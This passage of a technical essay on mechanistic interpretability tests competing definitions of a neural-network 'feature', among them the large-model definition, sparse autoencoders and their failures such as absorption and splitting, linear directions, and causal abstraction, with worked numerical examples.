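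This reply defends linear representation but not the large-model definition, because no network can have a neuron for each of infinitely many rays. A defender of the definition could say that only the seven days count as features. Olah suggests testing this by checking whether the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral and found that "very late" on a given day lay closer to the next day, while "very early" lay closer to the previous one. However, a mixture of separate Monday and Tuesday features would also lie between the two days, so the result favours a continuous feature but doesn't prove that one exists.

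The definition could instead allow a feature to have a small group of dedicated neurons. It would then need a rule for whether a group of neurons belongs to one feature or several. A test of whether the group can be split, like the one Engels and colleagues use, could serve as that rule, but the test would then largely determine what counts as a feature.

### Cats, cars and the training task

A vision network could be trained to open a gate for cats and cars but nothing else, using labels that distinguish only "cat or car" from everything else. Large networks trained on this task would probably have a neuron for "cat or car" near the output, so the definition would count that merged property as a feature. A rule against rewarding a neuron for tracking a particular property doesn't prevent this, because training rewards only the correct output. Since cats and cars look so different, earlier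 layers would probably still have separate neurons for them, and the definition would then count all three properties as features.

A model's task can give it different features from the ones people expect. Neel Nanda describes an example in a comment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. Wattenberg and colleagues had studied a language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. A nonlinear probe could tell whether each square was empty, black or white, but linear probes could not. This looked like evidence against the idea that features are directions. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features, and Nanda found that it represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which a linear probe can detect.

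The first linear probes failed because recovering a disc's colour requires multiplication. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The model represents m = ct, which is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc has m = 1 on half of the turns and m = −1 on the other half, so a probe can't recover the colour from m alone. It has to compute c = mt, and no weighted sum of m and t can replace that product.

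If the model had predicted only black's moves, "mine" and "black" would have been the same property. Whether "black disc" is a feature therefore depends on the task, and calling it one is an incomplete claim until someone names the task. This seems acceptable. The rules for legal moves are the same for both players, so a model that plays both sides can apply them more simply if it represents "mine" and "theirs". Task dependence matters less in practice for large language models, since they have to predict text on nearly every subject, and a model that confused cats with cars would often predict badly.

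### Units that prepare an output

Elhage and colleagues say the word "feature" should cover, among other examples, neurons that help a language model produce certain words. Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that some features are hard to interpret because people try to describe them by the inputs that activate them, when these features relate to something the network is computing or is about to do.

A neuron that makes "an" more likely as the next word is active before "apple", "hour" and "honest mistake". Someone who looked only at the input might call it polysemantic, but its effect on the output is always the same. A larger model can predict the coming noun in more texts, so its neuron for "an" may be active in more of them. A method that matches neurons by their activations may therefore fail to match these two, even though they have the same effect.

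A defender of the definition can replace "this model is about to write *an*" with "the next word is likely to be *an*", which is a property of the text and doesn't depend on any particular network. As language models get better, their predictions approach the same probabilities, so their neurons for "an" should become more alike. This replacement works for models that learn to predict text, but not for tasks with several equally good outputs. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, two large networks trained in the same way may settle on different sides. "About to turn left" then doesn't correspond to any fixed property of the input.

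Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a kind of representation, reported by Feng and Steinhardt, that has no fixed meaning. In a text like "Ann has the red car and Ben has the blue one", a model may link Ann to the red car by giving both similar vectors in a certain subspace, and link Ben to the blue car by another pair of similar vectors. Only the similarity matters, so the vectors themselves could be effectively random and differ from text to text. There may then be no direction that means "belongs to Ann", and so no neuron for a larger model to dedicate to it. A defender of the definition can accept that these markers are not features, but then even a complete list of a model's features would leave out part of how the model works.

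### Different routes to the same answer

Engels and colleagues mention earlier work, by Nanda, Zhong and others, on small networks trained to add numbers modulo m, the way hours add up on a clock face. These networks also represent numbers as points on circles, but they can compute the sum in at least two ways, known as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms.

In outline, the clock algorithm multiplies coordinates to add two angles α and β, using

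cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the corresponding formula for the sine. The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction (α + β)/2 or exactly opposite, and doubling either angle gives α + β.

On a clock face with 12 hours, measuring angles from 0 o'clock, the numbers 2 and 4 are at 60 and 120 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). The formula gives the cosine of the sum as −0.25 − 0.75 = −1, so the angle is 180 degrees, the position of 6. The midpoint is (0, 0.87), at 90 degrees, and doubling this also gives 180. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network that averages therefore needs additional circles to handle such pairs. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers, a quantity that the multiplication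 method doesn't need.

Suppose that a small network averages, while all sufficiently large networks multiply and have neurons for the products. The products would then be features and the midpoints would not, even though the small network computes with midpoints. It is not known to happen, but its possibility leads to the most serious objection to the definition:

1. To explain how a network M works, one has to identify the quantities that M itself computes with.
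2. Under the large-model definition, whether a property is a feature depends on the neurons of larger networks.
3. Larger networks may perform the same task using different intermediate quantities.
4. So M may compute with quantities that are not features, and some features may play no part in M.
5. The definition therefore does not identify the quantities needed to explain M.

A defender of the definition can accept the second half of step 4, because "giraffe" can be a feature even if M has never encountered a giraffe, and researchers can check separately whether M represents it. The first half is a problem for the definition. If M computes with midpoints, a circle of days or a general dog neuron, and larger networks have no neurons for these, then a description of M in terms of features leaves out the things that explain its behaviour.

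The third premise is empirical, and there is little direct evidence for or against it. Dravid and colleagues found many neurons that recur across model families, but they compared models of similar size, so their matches don't show whether large models keep the intermediate quantities of small ones.

### Whether small networks simulate larger ones

Elhage and colleagues have a possible answer to the objection. They hypothesise that the networks we observe are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, a small network does the same thing as an imagined larger one with the same features but no interference. The larger network would be a cleaner version of M, and its neurons would correspond to quantities that M really computes with.

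Elhage and colleagues' evidence comes from the networks that compute absolute values. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 100 features would need 200 neurons. Their networks had only 40. When the features were rare enough, these networks computed useful approximations for more than the 20 features that 40 neurons could handle without superposition. This shows that a small network can approximate some of what a larger one computes. It is hard to say how much, because Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by making the features rarer. That changes the task, so the losses of networks with more and less superposition are not comparable.

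The same experiments also show where the small network differs from the larger one it is supposed to simulate. In one network, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that store two features unequally, for example with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature has the value 1 and the second is absent, the neuron's activation is 2. The output for the first feature is then 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct, but the output for the second is 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 0. If only the second feature is present, with the value −1, the activation is ½, which gives the correct output for the second feature and an error of only ¼ in the first. Another neuron corrects the large error by pushing the second output below zero whenever the first feature would raise it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into 0. A network without interference would not need this second neuron,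 so a list of the larger network's features would not explain why the small network has it.

This problem may be much larger in real models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss the connections that interference creates between features. They call these connections central to explaining a model's behaviour in general, and not just on one input.

The larger network in the simulation hypothesis also differs from the one in the definition. It is imaginary, and its features are assumed to be those of M. The definition refers to networks that someone could train, and these may learn features for breeds where M has one for dogs, or for products where M has one for midpoints. To connect the two kinds of network, a researcher could train larger networks on the same task, list the properties that have dedicated neurons, and find the corresponding directions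 in M. Changing M's activations along these directions, as Engels and colleagues did with the circle of days, would show whether M computes with the same properties.

Without such a test, a defender of the definition can only appeal to the simulated network itself. Elhage and colleagues explain that someone who knew all of M's feature directions could construct this network by unfolding M's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. But those directions have to be found in M's own activations, and someone who can find them there no longer needs to train a larger network.

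## Sparse autoencoders as a substitute for the larger model

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for feature directions in a model's own activations. Bricken and colleagues based the method on the simulation hypothesis, which implies that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a set with more directions than the layer has neurons. An SAE that finds this set also approximately recovers the activations of the larger network's neurons.

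The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are neurons in the strict sense, because each has its own ReLU or similar nonlinearity. An SAE can therefore replace the larger model in the definition, so that a feature of a model M is a property that reliably has its own latent in a sufficiently large SAE trained on M's activations. This version covers features that M has only in superposition, and it doesn't depend on larger models that may work differently from M. But it gives a definite answer only if large SAEs trained on the same activations have latents for the same properties.

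Bricken and colleagues turned to SAEs after trying to train language models that had no superposition. They forced the activations to be very sparse, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This removed superposition, but neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off, and four features that never occur together. The features are equally common, and each comes before a different word. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts the next word perfectly after A and has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

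Neurons are scarce in this example, so it doesn't show that mixing would continue in a model with room for all four features. Still, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. An SAE avoids this particular problem because it is trained to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activations instead of the loss in predicting words.

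### One vector through the encoder and decoder

In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an SAE computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The encoder turns the activation vector x into an activation fᵢ for each latent, using the weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c. Training minimises the average of

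‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active latent, scaled by λ. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

For example, in the two-dimensional space used earlier, feature A lies along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has one latent for each feature, encoder weights and decoder directions that both equal these vectors, and zero biases. If an input contains only B, at strength 2, x is (−1, 1.73).

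1. The encoder's weighted sums are −1 for latent A, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for latent B, and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 for latent C.
2. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0.
3. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is x again, apart from rounding.
4. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

Both coordinates of x are nonzero, but only one latent is active. The penalty is needed because other sums give the same vector. The three directions add up to zero, so x also equals A + 3B + C. This sum has no error either, but its penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1.

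The penalty also causes shrinkage. If latent B has a bias of −0.1, its activation falls to 1.9. The error rises to 0.01, but the penalty falls to 0.38, so the total loss falls from 0.40 to 0.39. An SAE trained with this loss therefore tends to understate how strongly a feature is present.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They also trained a second transformer from a different random seed and compared SAEs with 4,096 latents on the two models. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' neurons. By this measure, latents came closer than neurons to meeting the definition's requirement that features appear "reliably".

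"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that a sparse autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return less specific latents covering roughly the same ground. This amounts to the large-model definition with a sparse autoencoder in place of the larger model.

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. In a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so most of the latents were not copies of neurons that Sonnet already had.

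They also measured how large an SAE has to be before a concept gets its own latent. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they compared how often a name occurs in text with whether each SAE had a latent for it. An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a name when the name's frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of living latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The fourth column of the table applies this rule.

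| Latents | Dead latents | Living latents | Rarest names likely to have a latent | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million | 11 |

By the same rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. This rule is the nearest thing to a measurement of "sufficiently large", although the counts are rough. Some latents counted as dead may only fire rarely, since a sample of 10 million tokens can easily miss a concept that occurs once in 12 million.

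It is less clear whether the rule describes the model or the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the model represents it poorly or because the SAE had too few examples of it. The SAE seems at least partly responsible, since Sonnet could list all the London boroughs but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of them. The SAE may still represent the other boroughs through combinations of latents. As Templeton and colleagues point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

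### Building the larger network

An SAE only describes a layer's activations, whereas the larger network in the simulation hypothesis would also compute them. A transcoder comes closer to that network because it can replace an MLP layer. Like an SAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it is trained to produce the layer's output from the layer's input.

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues used this idea to build replacement models, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes in detail. Their latents read from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP layers with these cross-layer transcoders, while keeping the attention layers, gives a network that can run on text. This network is larger than the original model, since replacing the MLPs in 18 layers takes 18 encoders and 171 decoders. With 32 latents for every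 dimension of the residual stream, these have about 42 times as many weights as ordinary MLP layers.

In an 18-layer transformer, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. If the simulation hypothesis is true, we should expect some mismatch, because the original's interference is an error relative to the larger network. But the transcoders' training counts every departure from the original as the transcoder's error, so the mismatch doesn't show which network has less interference.

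Researchers can make the match exact for a single prompt by copying the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model and adding back whatever each layer's transcoders failed to reproduce. These corrections have to be recalculated for every prompt, so they are not part of a general larger network.

### Latents that split

If the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues is right, larger SAEs should converge on a single list of features. In their SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a format that encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three that did, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

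Two of the three features responded mainly to letters and mainly to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that nobody had thought to look for. The split between letters and digits can also help the model predict the next token. The tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another digit token.

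However, splitting raises the same problem as the dog neuron that is replaced by neurons for breeds. If eleven specific latents replace the general latent for San Francisco, "San Francisco" is a feature at one dictionary size but not at another.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger SAEs do more than refine smaller ones. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (not made up of smaller units). They compared eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model from Google.

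To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent lowers the error, it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the combined SAE now counts the same information twice. In GPT-2, latents tended to lower the error when the cosine similarity between their direction and every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. (This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

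Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated it, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. So a smaller SAE leaves out some of what a larger one captures, and is not just a coarse summary of it.

### Latents made of other latents

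Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents of a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE could have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one for the blue square.

The loss is lower for the second solution. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, describing a blue square with both latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the diagonal reconstructs the vector just as well with a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Minimising the loss can therefore lead the SAE to combine properties even if colour and shape vary independently in the data and the model represents them separately.

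Taken further, this becomes a problem for the idealised list. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the exact description of an activation vector with the lowest loss is always a single latent pointing in its direction. With an unlimited dictionary, the loss would be lowest if every activation vector in the training data had its own latent, wherever the encoder can tell the vectors apart. The result would be a list of inputs, much like the data points that the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues memorised. "Sufficiently large" would therefore need an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the loss does not set the upper one.

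To look for combined latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It was correct 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

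The parts also resembled the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on the activations, so it is hard to treat the larger dictionary as more basic. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55 percent of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein that the parts lack. Directions for related concepts can also overlap even if the model doesn't build one concept from the others. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two models and no SAEs as large as those of Templeton and colleagues.

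### Latents with exceptions

A latent can also stay inactive on some inputs that have the property it appears to track. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first produced this failure in a toy example in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using four features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. After this change, the latent for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 had a direction that combined both features.

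The penalty again explains the result. Feature 0 was present in 25 percent of the inputs and feature 1 in 5 percent. With one latent for each feature, the average penalty is (0.25 + 0.05)λ = 0.30λ. In the SAE's solution, the first latent is active in 20 percent of the inputs, and the second is active in 5 percent, with a penalty of 1.41λ each time. The average is then (0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41)λ = 0.27λ. Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, so the one that matches the true features has the higher loss.

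Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and also found it in real models. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words and examined SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for the model. One latent detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" was active instead. It was about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

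Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. So on this word, the model's ability to identify the first letter depended on a latent whose natural label is "short".

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, several hundred in all, and adjusting size and sparsity did not seem to be enough to remove it. Absorption is a worse problem for the definition than splitting, because one can recover a general property after a clean split by adding up its parts. With absorption, the latent that seems to track words starting with S fails to activate on some of them, and these exceptions depend arbitrarily on which words have latents of their own.

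### Different seeds, different latents

Even SAEs of the same size learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared only 30 percent of their latents. Latents also differed between seeds across three language models and several types of SAE. They differed more in Top-k SAEs, which keep the k largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, than in SAEs with the penalty described above.

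One could answer that "reliably" is meant to exclude latents that depend on the seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives this answer some support. For every latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones each had little effect and responded mostly to rare details of wording. Requiring stability would therefore remove many latents but relatively little of what matters to the model's behaviour.

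Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from seed to seed, although each SAE divides a subspace differently. In a plane, for example, one SAE could place three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could place them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other, yet both sets cover the same plane. Using synthetic data with known multidimensional features, the researchers showed that SAEs can recover such a subspace while the individual latents remain arbitrary.

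Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* as a case where an explanation may be stable at one level while the units below it change. A definition based on single latents would miss that level, just as the definition based on single neurons leaves out the circle of days.

### Latents that come from the text

An SAE may also find structure that comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". Others responded to parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, but the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation of them.

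So a latent for a single token is weak evidence that training created a feature, since a network with scrambled weights can have one too. The trained model's richer latents seem to depend on training, though the researchers concluded this by inspecting the latents, not by making a numerical comparison. They also argue that because an SAE is trained only on the activations, and not on what the rest of the model does with them, the model must be responsible when changing a latent affects the output in a way that fits the latent's interpretation.

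Latents in trained models can also follow the wording more closely than the meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tested SAEs for five layers of GPT-2 on 407 words with two distinct senses, such as "bank". A latent counted as sense-blind if it was active for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32 percent of the latents active on these words were sense-blind in SAEs with 32,000 latents, and 22 to 33 percent were in SAEs with 128,000.

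Some of these latents may be good features, because "the word is *bank*" is also a property of the input. Others are harder to defend, such as one that was sense-blind for 232 words and active on almost half of all inputs, although its automatically generated label mentioned adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale. The study had only about ten sentences per sense, so the classification of an individual latent is noisy. But the similar totals at both sizes are evidence that a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily split a latent into separate ones for each sense.

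### Better objectives and nested dictionaries

Some of these failures may come from the way researchers train SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes several newer designs that avoid shrinkage. Top-k SAEs limit the number of active latents directly, so they don't need a penalty on the size of their activations. JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leave it unchanged above the threshold. JumpReLU SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error in comparisons at equal sparsity, but according to the survey, such gains do not reliably improve performance on later tasks.

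These changes don't remove the incentive for absorption. In a Top-k SAE, describing "short" with one latent instead of two lets another latent activate. Chanin and colleagues found the exception for "short" in SAEs that already used JumpReLU.

Nested dictionaries, also known as Matryoshka SAEs, address the incentive more directly. In training, a small group of latents must reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger group that includes the first must do the same, and so on. Suppose the small group in the toy example contains the latent for feature 0 but not the one for feature 1. On an input with both features, the squared error is 2 if the latent is inactive and 1 if it is active at full strength, though activating it also adds λ to the loss. If λ is well below 1, leaving a hole in the general latent therefore no longer lowers the loss. However, the researcher chooses the size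 of each group, so a nested dictionary provides several levels of detail without identifying one as correct.

Perhaps features form a hierarchy with no single correct level, so that "San Francisco" and its eleven more specific successors are all features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that if small dictionaries summarise large ones, finding the right number of latents matters less than it first seems. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

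This accounts for much of the splitting, but not for latents that combine properties from different branches, such as one for blue squares, which belongs under both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues also observed that latents sometimes merge between dictionary sizes, so the structure is more complicated than a tree. A list of features would then have to specify the dictionary size, the training objective and the strength of the sparsity pressure, as well as the model.

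### When activations determine the dictionary

Researchers call a dictionary identifiable if training can recover the true directions and activations, apart from their order and scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that classical theory guarantees this when the directions overlap little. When they overlap a lot, different combinations of them can produce the same vector.

For example, if each of the nine latents for coloured shapes has a direction that is the sum of its colour's direction and its shape's direction, then "blue square" plus "red circle" gives exactly the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square". Both descriptions use two latents and have the same sparsity penalty, so neither reconstruction error nor sparsity distinguishes them.

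Language models may well fall into this difficult case. Bricken and colleagues suspect that true features form clusters of similar directions, because features with similar effects on the output should produce similar activations. If so, most of the features on the idealised list they conjecture are the ones an SAE is least able to identify.

A recent alternative is to change the model so that the theory applies. According to the survey, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE while pushing the decoder directions to be orthogonal. This made the feature representation of each activation vector unique and easier to recover. But as with models trained to have no superposition, the changed model may not have the same features as the original.

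## Other definitions of a feature

Defining features by a larger model or a large SAE makes the list of features depend on the size and training of a second network. Researchers have also proposed definitions that refer only to the model under study. Some define a feature by what it tracks or causes, and others by the best way to divide the model's activations or weights into parts.

### A direction that varies with a property

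The simplest alternative defines a feature as a direction. In the formal version, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes to Park and colleagues (2024), a feature is a direction v in activation space for which the weighted sum v · a varies systematically with some property of interest, where a is the activation vector. Göring and colleagues also find this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and consider it more practical than the one based on sufficiently large networks.

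Defining a feature as a direction in activation space is easy to apply. A researcher trains a linear probe on labelled inputs to find a concept's direction, then adds that direction to the activations to see whether the output changes. Both steps have worked for many concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts this as evidence for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, as opposed to the strong version, that all of them do. But if a feature is a direction by definition, the claim that all features are linear cannot be false. The circle in which some models represent the days of the week would not count as a feature, so it could not be a counterexample.

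The definition is also far too broad. If cat has the direction (1, 0) and car has (0, 1), the projection onto (0.71, 0.71) varies with cat + car, so the sum is a feature too. A memorised example also qualifies, because the activation vector of training image 4,187 has a larger projection onto its own direction than any other vector of the same length. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a probe can nearly always separate 1,000 randomly labelled examples perfectly, so a direction is evidence of anything only if it also separates new examples.

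Feature dimensionality, which measures how much space a direction has to itself, doesn't solve this. Göring and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 examples of an artificial task, once with the correct labels and once with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. They expected a network that had learned useful features to have a high feature dimensionality for a few directions and a value near zero for the rest. The network trained on correct labels had this pattern in its first layer. In the final layer, only the network trained on shuffled labels had it, although its test loss was 6.4, compared with 0.0000002 for the other network.

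A feature can also keep its identity when its direction changes. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a network that learns a second task may rotate the direction for "yellow". If the direction moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), a later layer that still reads along (1, 0) recovers only 80 percent of the feature's strength. The paper describes this as one feature with a misaligned readout, and training can repair the readout if the feature still has its own dimension. If the feature were defined as the direction, the rotation would have replaced one feature with another.

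One feature can have several directions. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine an attention layer that adds a rotated copy of the preceding token's vector to each token's vector. If toxic content has the direction (1, 0) and the rotation is a quarter turn, then after the layer (1, 0) means the current token is toxic, and (0, 1) means the preceding token was. They call such copies "echo" vectors of a single feature.

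Echoes could explain why a direction that predicts a behaviour well may be poor at controlling it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word like "the". The probe will find (0, 1). But if the model's next word depends mainly on the toxicity of the current token, removing (0, 1) will change little. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it.

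*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses an even broader definition for its own purposes. It calls any subspace a feature, and treats whether the subspace means anything as a separate empirical question. This definition includes the circle of days, but it also counts every direction as a feature.

### A structure that predicts and affects a concept

*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds two requirements. It defines a feature associated with a concept c as a geometric structure in activation space that meets both of them:

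- **Prediction:** its activation predicts whether c is present or expressed.
- **Causal relevance:** its activation affects whether c is present or expressed in what the model does.

The structure can be a direction or a curved surface, so a circle can qualify. The second requirement rules out directions that merely correlate with the concept, such as one that carries a trace of a toxic word but that the model doesn't use. The two requirements also fit the philosophical notion of a representation, which Williams and colleagues describe as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour.

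The survey is not fully consistent about which concepts can have features. It first defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and says that a concept need not have a natural human description. A page later, it uses "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. On that wording, a chemical structure that only AlphaFold recognises could be a concept but could not have a feature. The formal definition, however, mentions only "a concept c", which under the survey's definition of a concept includes such a structure. This is the better reading, since the survey also says that some concepts are human-interpretable but that a concept need not be.

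The broader reading is hard to apply, though. To check whether a structure predicts a concept, a researcher needs examples labelled as having or lacking the concept, and no one can label them until someone has recognised the concept.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition of a feature now depends on what counts as a concept. People can identify "cat or car" in new pictures, the direction cat + car predicts it, and strengthening this direction could make a model more likely to mention cats or cars. Whether the direction is a feature then depends on whether "cat or car" is "distinct", which the survey does not define. The word "reusable" narrows the definition more, because it excludes a training example that the model recognises in only one context.

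The definition also does not imply that each concept has a single feature. In the survey's example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the model may also affect refusal. So finding one feature for a concept does not establish how the model represents the whole concept.

### Data that later steps can use

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a definition based on the intuition they find most helpful, that a feature is a unit of data useful for future computations. This definition doesn't mention concepts. They compare some features to the data structures of an ordinary program.

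This definition avoids the most serious objection to the large-model definition. If a small network adds numbers by averaging points on a circle, the midpoints are useful to its later layers, so they count as features whether or not larger networks have neurons for them. The arbitrary markers that link Ann to the red car also count, although they have no fixed direction.

But "useful" is hard to measure. Suppose a layer has two neurons that both detect French, and the next layer responds to whichever is more active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the model's ability to recognise French. If we tested the neurons by removing one at a time, we would conclude that neither is useful. Language models can have backup mechanisms like this. When Engels and colleagues moved a point on the circle of days, they replaced the rest of the activations with their average,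 partly to keep such mechanisms from interfering.

"Unit" is equally vague. If cat and car each have their own neuron, a later layer can detect cats by reading one neuron. If the two neurons instead track the sum and difference of cat and car, the layer has to combine both, but it can do this in one step with a weighted sum. Usefulness alone therefore gives little reason to prefer either pair as the features. A definition based on usefulness would also count memorised examples as features, because recognising a memorised text helps a model continue it.

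### A variable in a causal model

In causal abstraction, a feature is a variable in a simpler causal model that matches the network under interventions. This definition makes the feature's role in later computation precise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Geiger and colleagues developed methods for aligning a network's computations with a causal graph whose nodes are concepts humans can interpret.

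The test uses two inputs, a base input and a source input. The researcher chooses the part of the network's activations that is supposed to carry a variable V. They run the network on the base input, but replace that part with its value on the source input. They also run the simpler model on the base input with V set to its value on the source input. The two outputs should agree for every pair of inputs.

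For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The simpler model first computes S = x + y and then S + z. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the replacement changes S from 3 to 9, so the simpler model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the replacement, and agrees with the simpler model on all other pairs of inputs, S is a variable of the network in this sense.

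This definition has two advantages over defining a feature by its usefulness. It makes exact predictions that an experiment can refute, and it places each feature in an account of the whole computation. A variable can also take any kind of value, so the day of the week can be a single variable even if the network represents it as a circle.

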